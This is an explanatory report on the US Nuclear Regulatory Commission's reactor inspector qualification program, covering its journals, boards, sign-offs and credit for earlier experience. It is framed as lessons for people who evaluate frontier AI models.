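# How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission qualifies reactor inspectors, and what frontier-model evaluation could take from it

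## What reactor inspectors do and how they become qualified

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. A company with an NRC license to operate a reactor, called a licensee, runs the plant and is responsible for its safety. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the NRC the power to check that the licensee is meeting that responsibility. In January 2026, the NRC oversaw 94 reactors at 55 plants.

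Much of that checking consists of one or two people looking at a pump or a logbook and deciding whether what they see is acceptable. The NRC does not let new staff do this alone until they have completed a staged program of study, supervised practice and examination. Inspection Manual Chapter 1245 (IMC 1245), *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), sets out the program.

A frontier-model evaluator tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities or unsafe behavior and reports the findings. An evaluator might test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. The job resembles a reactor inspector's in ways that matter for training. Both people judge a hazardous system that someone else built, using only a sample of the evidence. Others then act on the judgment, usually without being able to repeat the work. Some of what works for the NRC may not transfer,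 though, because AI models are a newer technology than reactors and change faster.

### How the NRC grades a plant

The NRC inspects plants and grades its findings through the Reactor Oversight Process, which it started in April 2000. According to an NRC staff paper for the commissioners, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective.

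The process breaks plant safety into seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones. One covers the equipment that has to work after something goes wrong, and another covers workers' exposure to radiation. Licensees report figures every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. Inspectors report findings, which are shortcomings in how the licensee runs the plant.

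The NRC's *ROP Framework* describes how each inspection finding gets a color. Inspectors first screen the finding for its effect on risk. If it adds no significant risk, it is rated Green, or "very low safety significance", and the analysis stops. Other findings get a fuller risk assessment, which may involve the agency's risk experts, and are rated Green, White (low to moderate significance), Yellow (substantial) or Red (high). The NRC then uses the colors and the licensee's quarterly figures to decide how strongly to respond. The response can be an extra inspection or, in the most serious cases, suspension of the operating license.

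Every plant receives the same minimum set of "baseline" inspections. In February 2026 the NRC staff put these at 2,012 hours a year for a site with two pressurized-water reactors, which is about one employee's working year. Inspectors couldn't check a whole plant in that time, so the procedures require samples, such as a set number of fire areas and a set number of walks along a safety system.

The NRC is now cutting inspection hours. The commissioners voted for a leaner program on March 25, 2026, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total cut at 38 percent, including savings from 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections. The staff argued mainly that plants have improved. Since 2015, there have been about 70 percent fewer findings worse than Green per year, on average, than in 2000–2014, although the staff acknowledged that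 a change in the security thresholds caused some of the drop.

Green findings proved a less reliable measure because inspectors have not always agreed on what to record. The NRC writes up a problem as a finding only if it is more than minor, and inspectors have judged that differently. The number of Green findings varied among the agency's regions, most widely in 2013. Guidance and a round of training in 2015 narrowed the gap. But the NRC staff still considered the screening questions open to subjective interpretation, and noted that the effect of one-time training wears off as inspectors leave. Two fully qualified inspectors could therefore look at the same defect and only one of them write it up. The commissioners approved new screening criteria in the March vote.

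### Resident inspectors

A resident inspector is an NRC inspector stationed permanently at a nuclear plant. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, the agency tried the idea in 1974 and launched the full program in 1978. Each plant has at least two residents. The NRC counted about 150 residents in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

According to an NRC booklet, a resident inspector starts the day in the control room by asking the operators about the state of the plant, then attends the meeting where plant managers go through the day's planned work. The resident may then watch a test or a repair, walk through part of the plant, or read the licensee's records of problems to see whether the problems were fixed. Workers can bring safety concerns to the resident directly. If something breaks, the resident usually gives the NRC its first account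 of what happened.

Resident inspectors live near the plant and see the same people every day, which threatens their independence. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees, requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff, and reassigns them after seven years at most.

### One inspection, from sample to finding

Seabrook, a nuclear plant in New Hampshire, ran at or near full power from July through September 2026. During those three months, three resident inspectors, a reactor inspector and a health physicist (a specialist in radiation protection) carried out a routine inspection there. Their report, the NRC's *Seabrook Station* (2026), lists what they chose to inspect.

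The procedures set the kind of sample, and the inspectors chose the specific cases. One procedure covers equipment alignment, in which inspectors walk along a system to check that its valves, switches and power supplies are set correctly. They applied it to the emergency feedwater system after a test of two of its valves, and to the "B" emergency diesel generator during the week when the licensee had scheduled work on the "A" generator. That week was a sensible choice because work on one generator leaves the plant relying on the other. The inspectors also walked through four fire areas and watched licensed operators take their annual exam in the simulator.

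The inspectors identified one of the report's three findings themselves. Seabrook keeps a 405-kilowatt diesel generator for emergencies more severe than those the plant's designers planned for. Pins in its wiring harness had degraded, and the generator could not reliably supply power. NRC regulations require licensees to keep such equipment ready for use, so the defect was a violation as well as a finding. The NRC graded it Green and treated it as a "non-cited violation", which means the agency records the problem but takes no formal enforcement action, and the licensee has to correct it through its own program.

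On October 6 the inspectors went over the results with the plant's site vice president. On November 2 their branch chief in the regional office signed the covering letter, which gave the licensee 30 days to contest the violations or their grading. The NRC publishes such reports, along with any reply.

The other two findings were "self-revealed", the NRC's term for problems that become apparent through their effect on the plant or its operation. Corrosion had eaten through emergency cooling pipes in places, and a package of radioactive material had exceeded the surface radiation limit. But bad pins in a standby generator can go unnoticed until an emergency, so finding them depends much more on someone choosing to look, knowing what a generator needs to work properly and knowing which rule applies.

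### Specialists from the regional offices

Residents are generalists, so the NRC sends specialists from its four regional offices for subjects such as radiation protection, fire protection, cybersecurity or emergency planning. The two groups belong to separate divisions within each region. The NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* lists a small number of plants under each branch that manages residents; Seabrook's branch, for example, has three.

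Palisades, in Michigan, had such a visit between February 23 and March 20, 2026, while its owner was preparing to restart the plant and the reactor held no fuel. Three senior health physicists inspected radiation protection. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026) records that they observed or evaluated how workers left the controlled area, how the licensee surveyed material on its way out, and how it controlled particular jobs. They found elevated airborne radioactivity in two of those jobs. The NRC considered whether this called for a special inspection and decided it did not.

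The visit produced two Green findings. The licensee had not carried out its radiation protection program for work with high levels of alpha contamination, and it had not assessed the internal radiation dose of several people who had been in areas with elevated airborne radioactivity. The report came out on August 31, more than five months after the inspection ended. About a week later, a Michigan public radio story by Dwyer (2026), *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure*, reported the NRC's rating of very low safety significance. Listeners near the plant could not measure those doses themselves and had to rely on the inspectors.

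The 2026 overhaul is moving some of this specialist work to the residents. Engineering inspections had averaged 280 hours a year per site. The staff proposed an annual inspection of 175 hours, but the commissioners made it every three years, which the NRC calculates as about 58 hours a year. Residents are to help with that inspection and with others in areas such as security and emergency planning. In *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners therefore direct the staff to develop training for residents, as needed, in the areas they are taking over from specialists. They also order structured refresher training for all regional inspectors.

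### The path to full qualification

IMC 1245 sets the rules for qualifying inspectors, and a companion document, the NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023), explains the sequence. An inspector normally qualifies in the following order.

1. **Basic journal.** A qualification journal is the document that lists everything a trainee must complete and records each completion. Trainees can begin the basic one on their first day at the NRC, and it takes several months.
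2. **Basic Inspector Certification.** The trainee's immediate supervisor grants this. The holder may do limited inspection work that the supervisor assigns, perhaps a few procedures or a small part of several, under detailed supervision.
3. **General and technical journals.** The general journal teaches inspection and teamwork skills and is largely common to all inspectors. The technical journal covers one specialty, such as reactor operations, health physics or cybersecurity. Trainees can work on both at once.
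4. **Qualification board.** A panel of at least three people questions the candidate orally and recommends for or against full qualification.
5. **Full Inspector Qualification.** A senior manager, such as the head of the regional office, certifies the candidate. The inspector may now carry out the full range of inspection work independently, with routine supervision.
6. **Refresher training.** The inspector repeats certain training at set intervals to keep the qualification valid.

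Staff the NRC assigns to inspect must complete the program within 24 months. Basic Inspector Certification lets trainees do some useful work long before they finish, which makes the wait easier for them and the agency. The NRC also requires the basic journal first because it gives trainees enough background to learn from what they see at a plant. This arrangement adds work for supervisors, who must decide which tasks each trainee can handle and how closely to watch them.

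Future resident inspectors can instead take a newer competency-based route, in which mentors judge their performance on observed tasks against written standards. This route has its own journal and final assessment, and it lets trainees take on more work in stages.

The NRC lets technical experts who have never qualified as inspectors support an inspection only under the guidance of someone who is fully qualified, no matter how much they know about the equipment. The later inspection at Seabrook illustrates why knowing the equipment may not be enough. The job included spotting the bad pins, connecting them to a requirement, and grading the result in a way the licensee could challenge.

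## How the qualification standard is set and revised

To set a qualification standard, the agency starts with what training specialists call a job analysis. It lists the tasks its staff perform and works out what a person needs to know and be able to do for each one. Only then does it choose the training and the test. The analysis gives each course a purpose, and the agency can drop any course that no task requires.

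The NRC expects licensees to work this way too. Under its guidance for Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, companies list the knowledge, skills and abilities that plant operators need, based on a job and task analysis of the whole job.

According to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-007* (2026), in early 2026 the agency used a job task analysis to help separate its requirements for "limited" and full operator licensing examiners, who test people applying to run a reactor's controls. Limited examiners only help give and grade the practical operating tests, while full examiners also prepare those tests and handle the written exams.

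The training in the NRC's *Operator Licensing (OL) Examiner Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2026) follows from that difference. Everyone takes the course on operating tests, but only people seeking full qualification take the one on written exams. As the final test to qualify, a limited examiner has to give and grade a complete operating test while a chief examiner evaluates the performance.

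An inspector's job is harder to divide up than an operator's because much of it is judgment. The NRC therefore builds the inspector program on competencies. IMC 1245 defines a competency as a group of related knowledge, skills and attitudes. Knowledge means facts and concepts, a skill is a demonstrated ability to do a task, and an attitude is a way of working that reflects the agency's values, such as integrity and openness. The operators' list has "abilities" instead of "attitudes". Including attitudes makes sense for inspectors, because an inspector who knows a plant well can still fail by becoming too friendly with its managers.

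### The four competency areas

The NRC's *Inspector Competencies* (2023), an attachment to IMC 1245, divides the job into four areas and lists what the qualification board should check in each.

| Area | What an inspector must do, for example | What the board checks, for example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis and regulatory processes | Understand where the NRC's authority comes from | Whether the candidate sees how the law bears on routine tasks |
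| Technical expertise | Understand how a plant's design and operation protect the public | Nothing |
| Regulatory practices | Gather information independently and compare it with set criteria | Whether the candidate generalizes sensibly from data |
| Personal and interpersonal effectiveness | Work alone and use judgment when things get difficult | Whether the candidate admits not knowing an answer and can find it |

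The board does not verify technical knowledge, so trainees have to prove it earlier, through course exams and journal entries.

One competency in the fourth area is "self-management", which includes working independently and exercising judgment. The NRC's *Basic-level Training and Certification Journal* (2002) links it to an eight-hour entry on objectivity and professional conduct. The trainee reads the agency's conduct rules and answers questions about them. Some questions cover the limits on accepting rides from a licensee, joining coffee clubs and having a spouse or child in certain jobs. Another covers what NRC staff should do when they see unsafe work.

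Later, the board checks whether the candidate recognizes the limits of an inspector's authority and uses that authority fairly. To take an invented example, the board might describe a technician who is about to open the wrong valve and ask what the candidate would do. The NRC requires every board question to relate to something on the board's list. The valve question tests more than the journal entry, which a candidate can complete by reading carefully, because it requires the candidate to work out which rule applies and act on it.

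### A shared core and 17 technical journals

Inspectors differ most in technical knowledge, so the NRC has 17 technical journals. The NRC (2026) listed these versions of the journals as current on August 28, 2026.

| Journal | Specialty | Issued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | Reactor operations | June 2023 |
| C2 | Reactor engineering | June 2022 |
| C3 | Health physics | February 2017 |
| C4 | Reactor security | December 2022 |
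| C5 | Non-power facilities, such as research reactors | September 2025 |
| C6 | Emergency preparedness | August 2018 |
| C7 | Fire protection | April 2023 |
| C8 | Vendors (suppliers to the nuclear industry) | December 2025 |
| C9 | Senior reactor analyst (risk assessment) | June 2023 |
| C10 | Operator licensing examiner | February 2026 |
| C11 | Security risk analyst | September 2023 |
| C12 | Safety culture assessor | May 2025 |
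| C13 | Security of spent fuel storage | August 2013 |
| C14 | Cybersecurity | October 2022 |
| C15 | Construction | April 2021 |
| C16 | Operator licensing examiner, research and test reactors | September 2021 |
| C17 | Resident inspector | June 2025 |

Most trainees complete the basic and general journals plus one for their specialty. The shared training makes sense because fire protection inspectors and health physicists work on different subjects but both collect evidence, compare it with a requirement and explain the result to the licensee. An inspector who later changes specialty doesn't have to repeat that training.

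Four activities in the examiner journal also closely match activities for operations inspectors, and trainees can record them on both signature cards. Future residents on the competency-based route are the main exception to the shared core. They complete only C17, which the NRC built around tasks identified in a job-task analysis.

The issue dates span more than 12 years. An old date may mean that the work has hardly changed, or only that nobody has updated the journal. The NRC hasn't revised its health physics track since 2017. An organization that tests AI models could use the same combination of core and specialties, but it probably couldn't go that long without revising a technical track.

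### Who can change the standard

Two headquarters offices set the requirements. The Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response is responsible for five journals: reactor security, emergency preparedness, security risk, spent fuel storage security and cybersecurity. The Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation sets the requirements for the activities it runs, which include most of the other specialties. Branch chiefs in these offices maintain the journals with help from the regions and the agency's training staff. Anyone who proposes a change to the inspection program must consider how it would affect training.

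The regions have a say through two groups. A curriculum committee, with managers and staff from every region, reviews proposed changes to the program and implements them where appropriate. A steering group of senior managers from headquarters and the regions recommends changes to courses, sets continuing training requirements and approves refresher training. The NRC lists only its own staff as members of either group.

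When a new version comes out, trainees who are partway through switch to it and get credit for the work they have already done. New post-qualification training normally doesn't apply to people who qualified earlier, unless the NRC specifically says it does. This saves a lot of retraining, but it means two fully qualified inspectors in the same specialty may have met different requirements.

Regional offices may not add their own qualification requirements. Only the program offices can approve a deviation, such as letting a trainee take courses out of order. This keeps the requirements the same in all four regions, which helps when inspectors from different regions work together or when inspectors move between regions.

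Local managers can remove requirements for an individual trainee but can't add any. A branch chief can excuse a trainee from a requirement on the basis of earlier experience, with a written justification. But a region that keeps seeing the same weakness in its trainees can't hold back their qualification until they complete an extra course. It has to persuade headquarters to change the qualification journal for everyone.

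A uniform list also does not guarantee that inspectors will judge alike. The regions' numbers of Green findings diverged most widely in 2013, after the regions had been using the national journals for over a decade.

### Revisions since 2002

The present structure dates from April 5, 2002. The NRC had revised the chapter a year earlier (*Change Notice 01-011*, 2001), but in 2002 it started over, deleting 30 sections, some dating from the 1990s, and issuing a basic journal, a general journal and seven technical ones (*Change Notice 02-014*, 2002). The new basic journal required trainees to practice a task until they could meet the criteria, with no set number of repetitions.

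The NRC revised the program again in 2003, and its *MC-1245 Revised Documents* (2003) package includes an 11-page summary of feedback. In 2005, the Office of the Inspector General, which audits the agency independently of its management, prompted another change. On its recommendation, the NRC required operations inspectors who move to a new reactor type to take training on that manufacturer's design within two years. Later revisions mostly added specialties, including fire protection in 2009, safety culture in 2011 and construction in 2017.

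In 2016 the NRC reviewed the whole inspector training program. McCree (2017), then the agency's executive director for operations, reported the results to the commissioners in *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment for Calendar Year 2016*. A team from headquarters, the regions and the NRC's Technical Training Center read the program's rules, held interviews and ran a survey. It looked at refresher training, the supply of qualified inspectors and ways to make initial qualification more efficient.

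The team called the program "robust and effective" at giving inspectors the knowledge and skills they need. This is limited evidence, because the team came from inside the agency and, as McCree describes its methods, did not test inspectors or compare their work. The team's criticisms are more informative. Staff did not seem to fully understand some of the flexibility the program already allows. The team also wanted grading criteria for qualification boards and for individual study activities (the journal entries that trainees complete by reading and discussion), partly to reduce inconsistencies.

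The NRC adopted some of the recommendations in August 2018. It encouraged supervisors to give credit for earlier experience, hold mock boards for candidates and delegate sign-offs to people with current knowledge of the subject. Delegation matters because a sign-off records a qualified person's judgment that a trainee has met the criteria of one journal entry, and a supervisor who has not used a procedure for years may not notice a poor answer about it.

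The grading criteria are harder to find. In 2020 the NRC added guidance on what boards should ask, but the June 2025 chapter still has no scale for grading the answers. The February 2026 examiner journal has a 16-hour entry on the history and organization of operator licensing. One criterion is that the trainee can discuss the layout and main parts of the regulation on operators' licenses. The entry doesn't specify what an adequate discussion must cover, so two supervisors could reasonably disagree about whether to sign off on it.

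The NRC added the competency-based route for residents to IMC 1245 in its revision of June 18, 2025. By August 28, 2026, it had not changed the main chapter again, but it had reissued three technical journals: C5 in September 2025, C8 in December 2025 and C10 in February 2026. The C10 revision let branch chiefs approve credit for earlier experience without a division director's signature. The NRC had not revised the resident journal or the rules on maintaining qualifications since June 2025, despite the commissioners' training orders of March 2026.

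### How the NRC monitors the program

At least once a year, the program offices review qualification board results, feedback forms from staff and comments from the regional members of the curriculum committee. These sources can reveal a course that confuses trainees or a subject that candidates often get wrong. They are less likely to reveal a defect that inspectors keep missing at plants, because the boards and the inspectors may both be unaware of it.

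The NRC's *Calendar Year 2016 ROP Self-Assessment Metric Report* counts the inspectors and operator licensing examiners who did not remain fully qualified. A count of five or fewer was rated Green, six to nine Yellow, and ten or more Red. More than three in one region called for a separate evaluation. The agency equated ten lapses with about 95 percent compliance, which implies a workforce of roughly 200. The 2016 count was two, so the rating was Green.

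The metric was based partly on the NRC's review of its failures at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where corrosion had eaten deep into the reactor vessel's lid before anyone discovered it in 2002. But the metric only shows whether people have kept up their required training, so an inspector whose supervisor signed off on weak answers counts the same as an excellent one.

A separate metric for staffing at each plant counts resident inspectors who have only Basic Inspector Certification, so a site could look fully staffed while one of its residents was still a trainee.

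The NRC also tracked whether its grading of findings was predictable and repeatable, which comes closer to measuring judgment. According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations*, it fully met its target for this in 2016. But the metric covered only findings worse than Green, and 99 percent of that year's more than 500 findings were Green. The metric also left out the decision on which the regions had differed most, which was whether to record a small problem at all.

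## Courses, study activities and supervised practice

An operations inspector on the standard route works through three qualification journals. Each ends with a signature card that lists the journal's courses and activities, with space beside each for the trainee's initials and the supervisor's signature. The three cards have 79 lines in total.

| Journal | Courses | Study activities | On-the-job activities |
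| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic (Appendix A) | 14 | 27 | 6 |
| General (Appendix B) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Reactor operations (Appendix C1) | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Trainees complete study activities by reading and discussion, and on-the-job activities by doing inspection work under supervision. The basic journal is mostly reading. In the operations journal, practical work takes up 294 of the 492 hours the NRC expects trainees to spend on activities, not counting courses.

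### What the three journals cover

Most of the study activities in the NRC's *Basic Level Training and Qualification Journal* (2025) cover how the agency works, including how it enforces its rules, handles allegations and deals with the media. Trainees can take all but two of the courses online. The NRC kept long classroom courses to a minimum at this level so that trainees could work flexibly and at their own pace.

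The on-the-job activities take the trainee into a plant. In one, the trainee spends about 32 hours on tours with a qualified inspector. In another, the trainee visits the control room for three hours and must then explain why an inspector should never operate the controls, even in an emergency.

The NRC added a 24-hour activity on emergencies in 2020, after staff reported gaps in knowledge when inspectors who were not fully qualified filled in at short-staffed sites. Such a trainee may be the only NRC person at the plant when something goes wrong, and is then hard to supervise closely. The activity teaches trainees where the emergency equipment is and what to do first, which seems a sensible minimum.

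The NRC's *General Proficiency–Level Training and Qualification Journal* (2025) includes courses on interviewing people, dealing with the media and finding the root cause of an incident. In one study activity, the trainee picks about six problems that the licensee logged in the past month and compares its response with the regulations. In another, future operations inspectors watch videos about past accidents, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The NRC introduced the videos in 2004, after Davis-Besse, to reinforce a questioning attitude. It is hard to know whether the activity works, because the trainee only has to discuss the events and the issues they raised.

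The emergency drill in the same journal is a better test of judgment. The trainee watches the licensee's staff respond to a simulated emergency without prompting them, and shares no criticisms until the licensee has finished its own review. The trainee then judges whether the licensee could protect the public in a real emergency and reports that judgment to the lead NRC inspector, who can compare it with their own.

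The NRC's *Reactor Operations Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2023) covers the plant in much more detail. In its longest activity, which takes about 80 hours, the trainee and a supervisor or senior resident choose two systems that matter in an accident. The trainee collects the drawings, procedures and operating limits for each system, walks along the equipment, writes down anything that looks abnormal and reviews the list with a qualified inspector.

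In another activity, the trainee investigates an unplanned reactor shutdown using plant data and interviews, then compares the results with the licensee's conclusions. If the two differ significantly, the trainee discusses why with a supervisor. A trainee whose plant has no unplanned shutdown during the training period can use the records of an old one. This avoids delaying the program, but the trainee doesn't get to work out what happened before anyone has written it up.

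### How a journal entry works

Entries in all three journals follow much the same layout. The table shows the parts of two entries, a study activity from the operations journal and an on-the-job activity from the basic journal.

| Part of the entry | Grading a finding (ISA-OPS-8) | Joining an inspection (OJT-5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Learn to rate findings at a reactor that is running | Learn the tasks inspectors commonly perform |
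| Competency areas | Inspection, technical expertise, regulatory framework | Inspection, communication, teamwork, self-management |
| Expected effort | 20 hours | No set time or number of inspections |
| References | Eight, mainly the NRC's rules for grading findings | Five, including the inspection program and the plant's safety analysis |
| Evaluation criteria | Eight | Eight |
| Tasks | Five | Eleven |
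| Sign-off | A line on the operations card | A line on the basic card |

The criteria come before the tasks so that trainees know what they will have to show. Trainees track their own progress and finish every task before they meet the supervisor for evaluation. The hours are only estimates.

This layout makes it easy to see what a trainee has covered. But how demanding an entry is depends on its evaluation criteria, and most criteria begin with "discuss" or "describe". The basic journal's eight-hour entry on finding information on the NRC's websites has no criteria, so the supervisor's signature can show little more than that the trainee completed the activity.

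### Grading a finding

In ISA-OPS-8, the trainee learns to apply the color ratings by reading the grading rules, looking at real findings of each color where examples are available, and then working through four written scenarios.

For each scenario, trainees explain how the licensee's mistake led to the equipment problem. They then use the screening questions to decide whether the finding is Green or needs a more detailed risk evaluation. They discuss the possible results of the detailed evaluation with a senior reactor analyst, a risk specialist in the regional office, but don't do that evaluation themselves. Finally, they defend their answer to a supervisor or another qualified inspector.

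Scenario B involves a steam generator, in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils separate water outside them. Over three days in September 2021, radiation alarms at the plant came on and cleared several times. The operators then reduced power and shut the reactor down. One of the tubes had cracked and was leaking.

The licensee had examined the same tube in 2020, and its data showed a clear sign of a flaw at that spot. Neither of the two analysts who read the data reported it, because it didn't meet the criteria in the licensee's guidelines. Heavy noise in the data also made flaws harder to see, and the licensee had not adjusted its methods to compensate.

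The licensee's mistake was using examination methods that could not reliably find the crack. A trainee might confuse that mistake with the crack itself, which is the condition of the equipment. The NRC bases the grade on how much the cracked tube added to the risk of an accident. One criterion is that the trainee can explain why the NRC grades a finding on its immediate cause instead of its root cause. Here, a trainee who kept asking why the guidelines were poor could end up discussing the licensee's management and never get to the risk.

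The facts about that risk are mixed. The plant's operating limits required the tube to withstand three times the normal pressure difference, which it could not do, and it leaked more than the limit for accidents. But it would have survived the pressure from a broken main steam line, and the plant's pumps could replace the lost water. The trainee has to decide which of these facts matter for the screening questions.

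The other scenarios involve different kinds of mistake:

- In scenario A, a nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel leaks again after a repair, because workers used the wrong weld wire and heat treatment.
- In scenario C, the licensee assumes that ventilation instruments will work at 95 volts, which is below the manufacturer's specification. It tested this once but later replaced some instruments without testing the new ones. A separate calculation shows that the instruments would still work.
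- In scenario D, a design flaw could disable several parts of the backup system that feeds water to the steam generators. The licensee upgrades a valve to fix this, but the valve still depends on a power supply that isn't built to safety standards.

Scenario C looks easiest to rate Green, since the equipment could still do its job. That makes it useful practice, because a trainee who has just found a clear error in a licensee's calculation may be inclined to overrate the error.

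The exercise makes trainees justify a grade to someone who has done the work before. The published journal has no model answers, so the exercise relies heavily on that person. Every trainee gets the same four scenarios and could ask a colleague for the answers. The NRC removed two outdated scenarios in 2016, so it does maintain the set to some extent.

A bigger limitation is that each scenario already explains what went wrong, so trainees practice grading a problem but not noticing one, which was the hard part with the bad pins at Seabrook. In a separate 45-hour activity in the NRC's basic journal, they practice deciding whether a problem is worth recording. They compare an issue with the agency's examples of minor ones and then draft the text for an inspection report.

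### Joining an inspection

In OJT-5, a trainee goes through a whole inspection, first as an observer and then as a member of the team. Preparation starts with the NRC's inspection plan for the site. The trainee joins a planning call with the licensee, helps write the plan for this inspection, and reads earlier inspection reports and the relevant procedures.

At the plant, the trainee watches the opening meeting with the licensee and then follows a qualified inspector to see how they apply a procedure, interview staff, watch work and check records. The trainee discusses the results with the lead inspector and observes the briefing for NRC managers, the preliminary briefing for the licensee's managers and the closing meeting.

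The trainee then drafts some of the plan and carries out inspection tasks. The supervisor decides which parts of the meetings and briefings the trainee is ready to lead. For example, a trainee might explain the scope of the inspection at the opening meeting and leave the closing meeting to the lead inspector.

As with other practical tasks, the NRC doesn't require a set number of inspections, and trainees keep taking part until their supervisor is satisfied. This avoids holding back fast learners, and it prevents trainees from finishing just because they have sat through five inspections. But a supervisor who is short of inspectors could decide that one inspection was enough.

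The criteria do little to protect the supervisor from that mistake. The trainee has to hand over an inspection plan, but otherwise only describes or discusses the documents, the meetings and the work. A supervisor could check all of this in an office by reading the plan and listening to the trainee. A careful supervisor would also ask the inspector who was at the plant how the trainee performed, but the entry doesn't require it.

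Some activities in the operations journal are stricter in this respect. In the 80-hour activity on plant systems, the trainee must locate components during a tour, point out the instruments worth watching and explain why anything unusual is abnormal. A supervisor on the tour can see whether the trainee missed something. This takes more of the supervisor's time than a conversation, which may be why only some activities work this way.

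### Reactor courses and simulators

Every reactor inspector starts with an introductory course called Reactor Concepts. An older textbook for it, the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual*, covers fission, the two main reactor types, the effects of radiation, refueling and nuclear waste. Many people who took the course were not technical staff. The course gives new inspectors the vocabulary to follow a conversation at a plant, but it can't prepare them to challenge an engineer.

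Operations inspectors then take the NRC's "full series" of courses on one reactor type. In a pressurized-water reactor, the water that cools the fuel stays liquid and makes steam in a separate circuit. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils inside the reactor vessel. The two types have different safety systems, so it makes sense to teach them separately.

The NRC's Technical Training Center in Chattanooga, Tennessee, runs these courses. They include classroom work on the plant's systems and time on a control room simulator, where a computer model of the plant drives the instruments and alarms. In 2016 the NRC added material on event reporting rules, so trainees can connect what they see in the simulator with what a licensee would have to report to the agency.

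Inspectors never operate a real plant, but simulators are useful to them because they have to judge whether operators responded properly to an emergency. This is difficult to learn at a plant that is running normally. One risk is that trainees learn the simulator's plant too well and expect the plant they inspect to behave the same way.

Simulators also need replacing as plants change. CORYS, a simulator maker, announced in *A Next-Generation Simulator for the USNRC* that the center was due to begin training on a new one in 2026. Inspectors' knowledge needs updating too, and the NRC accepts that someone who has been away from a reactor type for about ten years may need to repeat the original courses.

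Some courses end with a written examination, and the pass mark for most of these is 70 percent. A trainee who fails an examination studies the material they got wrong and takes another examination on it. A trainee who fails an entire course may repeat it if the division director approves. Courses without an examination require only that trainees attend in full and complete the class activities.

Examinations have an advantage over journal entries because the training staff run them and have less reason than a supervisor to hurry a trainee along. Retesting only the weak areas also saves time. But a trainee can pass with 30 percent of the answers wrong, and the mark doesn't show whether the gaps are in minor details or in how the emergency cooling works. IMC 1245 doesn't limit retakes or require a higher mark on safety-critical subjects. The qualification board asks only a limited number of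 technical questions and concentrates on how candidates apply what they know, so a gap that remains after the course may go unnoticed until the inspector is at a plant.

The NRC (2025) requires future resident inspectors on the competency-based route to take only a few formal courses and offers the others as a resource.

### Who signs, and what a signature proves

The trainee's immediate supervisor normally signs off on each entry. Under the basic journal, the supervisor may also choose other fully qualified people to help the trainee and evaluate the work. The NRC advises delegating sign-offs to people who have recently used their knowledge of the subject, which is a stricter standard than being qualified.

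One study activity in the operations journal teaches trainees to check whether equipment is "operable", meaning able to perform its safety function. The NRC rewrote much of that activity in 2020 because its guidance on the subject had changed. A supervisor who last made such a judgment in 2015 might accept an answer that was correct then, while an inspector who had recently applied the new guidance would be more likely to object.

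Some activities require the trainee to talk to a specialist. For the activity on safety culture (how much weight an organization gives to safety in practice), the specialist must be a qualified safety culture assessor. They discuss the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, how similar problems could develop at a nuclear plant, and two real assessments of plants. Few branch chiefs could lead that discussion as well as someone who does such assessments.

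The drawback of delegating sign-offs is that the supervisor sees less of the trainee. Six colleagues might each sign for a few activities and notice the same small weakness, such as a habit of accepting the licensee's explanation too quickly, but not think it serious enough to mention. The supervisor still has to certify that the trainee is ready for the qualification board, and may be the only person who could have put these observations together.

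A sign-off could also easily become a formality. The supervisor has up to 79 lines to deal with, the trainee has to finish within 24 months, and the supervisor probably needs another inspector. If a trainee brings in four finished activities at once, the supervisor might ask a couple of general questions about each and sign. The card would look the same as if the supervisor had questioned the trainee for three hours.

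The card has no space for the questions, the quality of the answers or the number of attempts. If a colleague holds the discussion and the supervisor signs, the card doesn't identify the colleague. A colleague with current knowledge can evaluate the trainee well, but delegating the discussion doesn't ensure that they will. A short note of what the trainee could do, and who saw it, would let a manager check a few of the sign-offs later.

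### Credit for earlier experience

Equivalency is credit for earlier experience or training in place of a program requirement. The NRC tells its managers to accept such experience whenever possible. Branch chiefs make the decision and can get advice from the Technical Training Center. Each journal has a form that lists its courses and activities, with space to describe the equivalent experience for each.

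There are strong reasons to excuse experienced hires from introductory courses. Someone who has operated a reactor for ten years would learn little from an introduction to power plant engineering, and requiring the course would delay useful work. The NRC also competes with licensees for such people, who may not want to start as beginners.

Giving a trainee credit for a familiar subject is risky when an inspector has to understand it differently. A former operator will know a plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its license, because operators have to follow them every day. The operations journal's activity on the subject also covers the legal basis for those limits and a related manual, and the trainee has to explain whether an inspector can base a violation on that manual. An operator may never have had to think about that question. It would be reasonable to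 give this person credit for the engineering course but not for the whole activity on technical specifications.

The NRC's documents also differ on who has to agree. IMC 1245 gives the decision to the branch chief, but the forms in the basic, general and operations journals still have a line for the division director's approval, unlike those in the revised examiner journal. Dropping the second signature speeds up the process but removes a check on a branch chief who may be eager to fill a vacancy.

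A division director who has doubts can ask the trainee to take an equivalency examination instead of attending a particular course. The training organization or its contractors give the examination. It tests what the trainee knows now, which is better evidence than a job title from eight years ago. But it is optional, so the trainees who most need it may never take it. It also can't test whether someone can conduct an interview or notice a problem while walking through a plant.

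Since 2022, the director of the NRC's reactor oversight division has also been able to approve a completely different route to qualification. A memo must explain how the alternative covers the inspector competencies. This lets the agency try a new kind of training without rewriting the whole manual, but the result depends on how carefully someone checks the explanation.

### Taking courses out of order

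The NRC arranges its courses so that trainees learn the basics before more complex material. To change the order for one trainee, the supervisor sends a request to headquarters, where the branch responsible for IMC 1245 passes it to the relevant technical experts. The supervisor must explain how the trainee will get the full benefit of the course without having taken the earlier one.

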